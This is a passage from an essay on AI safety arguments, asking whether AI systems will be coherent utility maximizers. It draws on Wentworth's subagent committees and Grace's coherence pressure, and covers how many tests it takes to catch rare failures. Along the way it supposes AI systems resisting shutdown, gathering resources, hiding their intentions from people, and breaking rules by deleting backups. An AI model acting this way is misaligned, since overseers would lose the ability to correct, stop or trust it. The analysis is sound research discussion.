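A system might also lack a single utility function because it is better described as several agents. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines a two-member committee that changes its pizza only if both members agree. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. They won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but they will swap either for a pizza with both. The committee doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom, but nobody can run a money pump on it, because it never trades in a circle.

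Wentworth argues that such a committee of utility maximizers can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. His main real-world example is a financial market. What the market will buy depends on which traders have become rich, so two markets with the same prices can behave differently. A market therefore generally has no utility function, although it is very hard to exploit. He leaves out uncertainty and calls the extension to gambles a wide-open problem.

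If an AI system works like this committee, it is less likely to pursue one goal without limit, because any member can block a plan that sacrifices what it cares about. It is no less likely to gather resources, since the pepperoni member and the mushroom member both need an oven. A single member could stop the committee from disabling its off switch, but developers would have to create a member that objects, which is not obviously easier than training one agent to leave its off switch alone. Vetoes also protect whatever is already happening, so if the system is running and one member wants it to continue, the committee won't agree to stop.

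Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are, and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) revisits the argument. The members can often gain by making a deal. Suppose one of two offers will arrive tomorrow, with equal probability. One is worth 5 to the pepperoni member and costs the mushroom member 1, and the other does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses both. If the members agree today to accept whichever arrives, each can expect to gain

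0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.

A committee that makes enough deals like this will start to behave like one agent with one utility function. But its members have to foresee the offers and trust each other to keep the agreement. Several programs that work together for a month may be able to do this. It seems harder for the characters that one network plays in separate conversations, because they have no common memory in which to record a deal.

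### Accidents and trust

If a system's behaviour varies unpredictably, we have less reason to fear that it will steadily pursue a bad goal and more reason to fear accidents. Hägele and colleagues expected capable systems to behave unpredictably on hard tasks. Suppose a company tells its agents never to delete a backup, and they follow this rule 999 times in 1,000. If the rule applies 10,000 times a day, they will delete about ten backups a day, even if none of them has the goal of deleting backups.

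Variation also makes it harder to know when to trust a system. A tester who tries a situation once will find out if the model always breaks a rule there, but she will probably miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 tries. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 tries without a failure. For the same confidence that it is below one in a million, she needs about three million, which is impractical if each try is a week's work.

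The same unreliability makes it harder for a system to deceive people. An agent that hides its intentions with probability 0.99 at each step has only a 0.7% chance of hiding them for 500 steps. A slip helps people only if they notice it, understand what it means, and can still respond.

### The case that incoherence won't protect us

Developers have strong reasons to remove incoherence that ruins long tasks, because customers pay for agents that finish the job. They will work on getting agents to notice and repair errors whether or not they care about the axioms. Progress could look slow and then become fast. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps has an 8% chance of completing 500 steps with no unrepaired error if it repairs half its errors, and a 61% chance if it repairs 90% of them. Long plans that seem out of reach for one model could therefore be feasible for the next.

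AI Impacts, setting out Katja Grace's case for a pressure towards coherence, suggests that this pressure would reduce the conflict between a system's aims without changing them much. Suppose a creature will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. As it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to lose interest in balls and start wanting to ride a dolphin. Similarly, a system that inconsistently wants money or high scores would come to pursue them more effectively. If this is right, the aims of present systems are some guide to those of later ones, even though present aims are inconsistent.

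Grace writes that, for all we know, the pressure toward coherence may often be too weak to matter. An agent with circular preferences might even reason that it must be better off with less money, since every trade was an improvement.

A defender of the risk arguments can also say that a system need only be coherent in the situations that matter. If it always prefers continuing to run over shutting down, and acts on that preference, it is no safer for lacking a consistent preference between, say, a kayak and a parrot. An average coherence score over hundreds of unrelated outcomes could easily hide such a preference about shutdown, or hide the lack of any stable one in a system that scores very well. Researchers can find out by testing that choice directly, in many wordings and separate conversations, with real tools and a requirement that the system give something up to interfere.

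How much this reply helps depends on the conclusion being defended. A system needs to be consistent about only one comparison to defend its goals, and it needs even less consistency to gather computing power. But a system that pursues one goal without limit has to make consistent trade-offs between that goal and everything else it could affect, so it would need to be consistent in nearly all situations.
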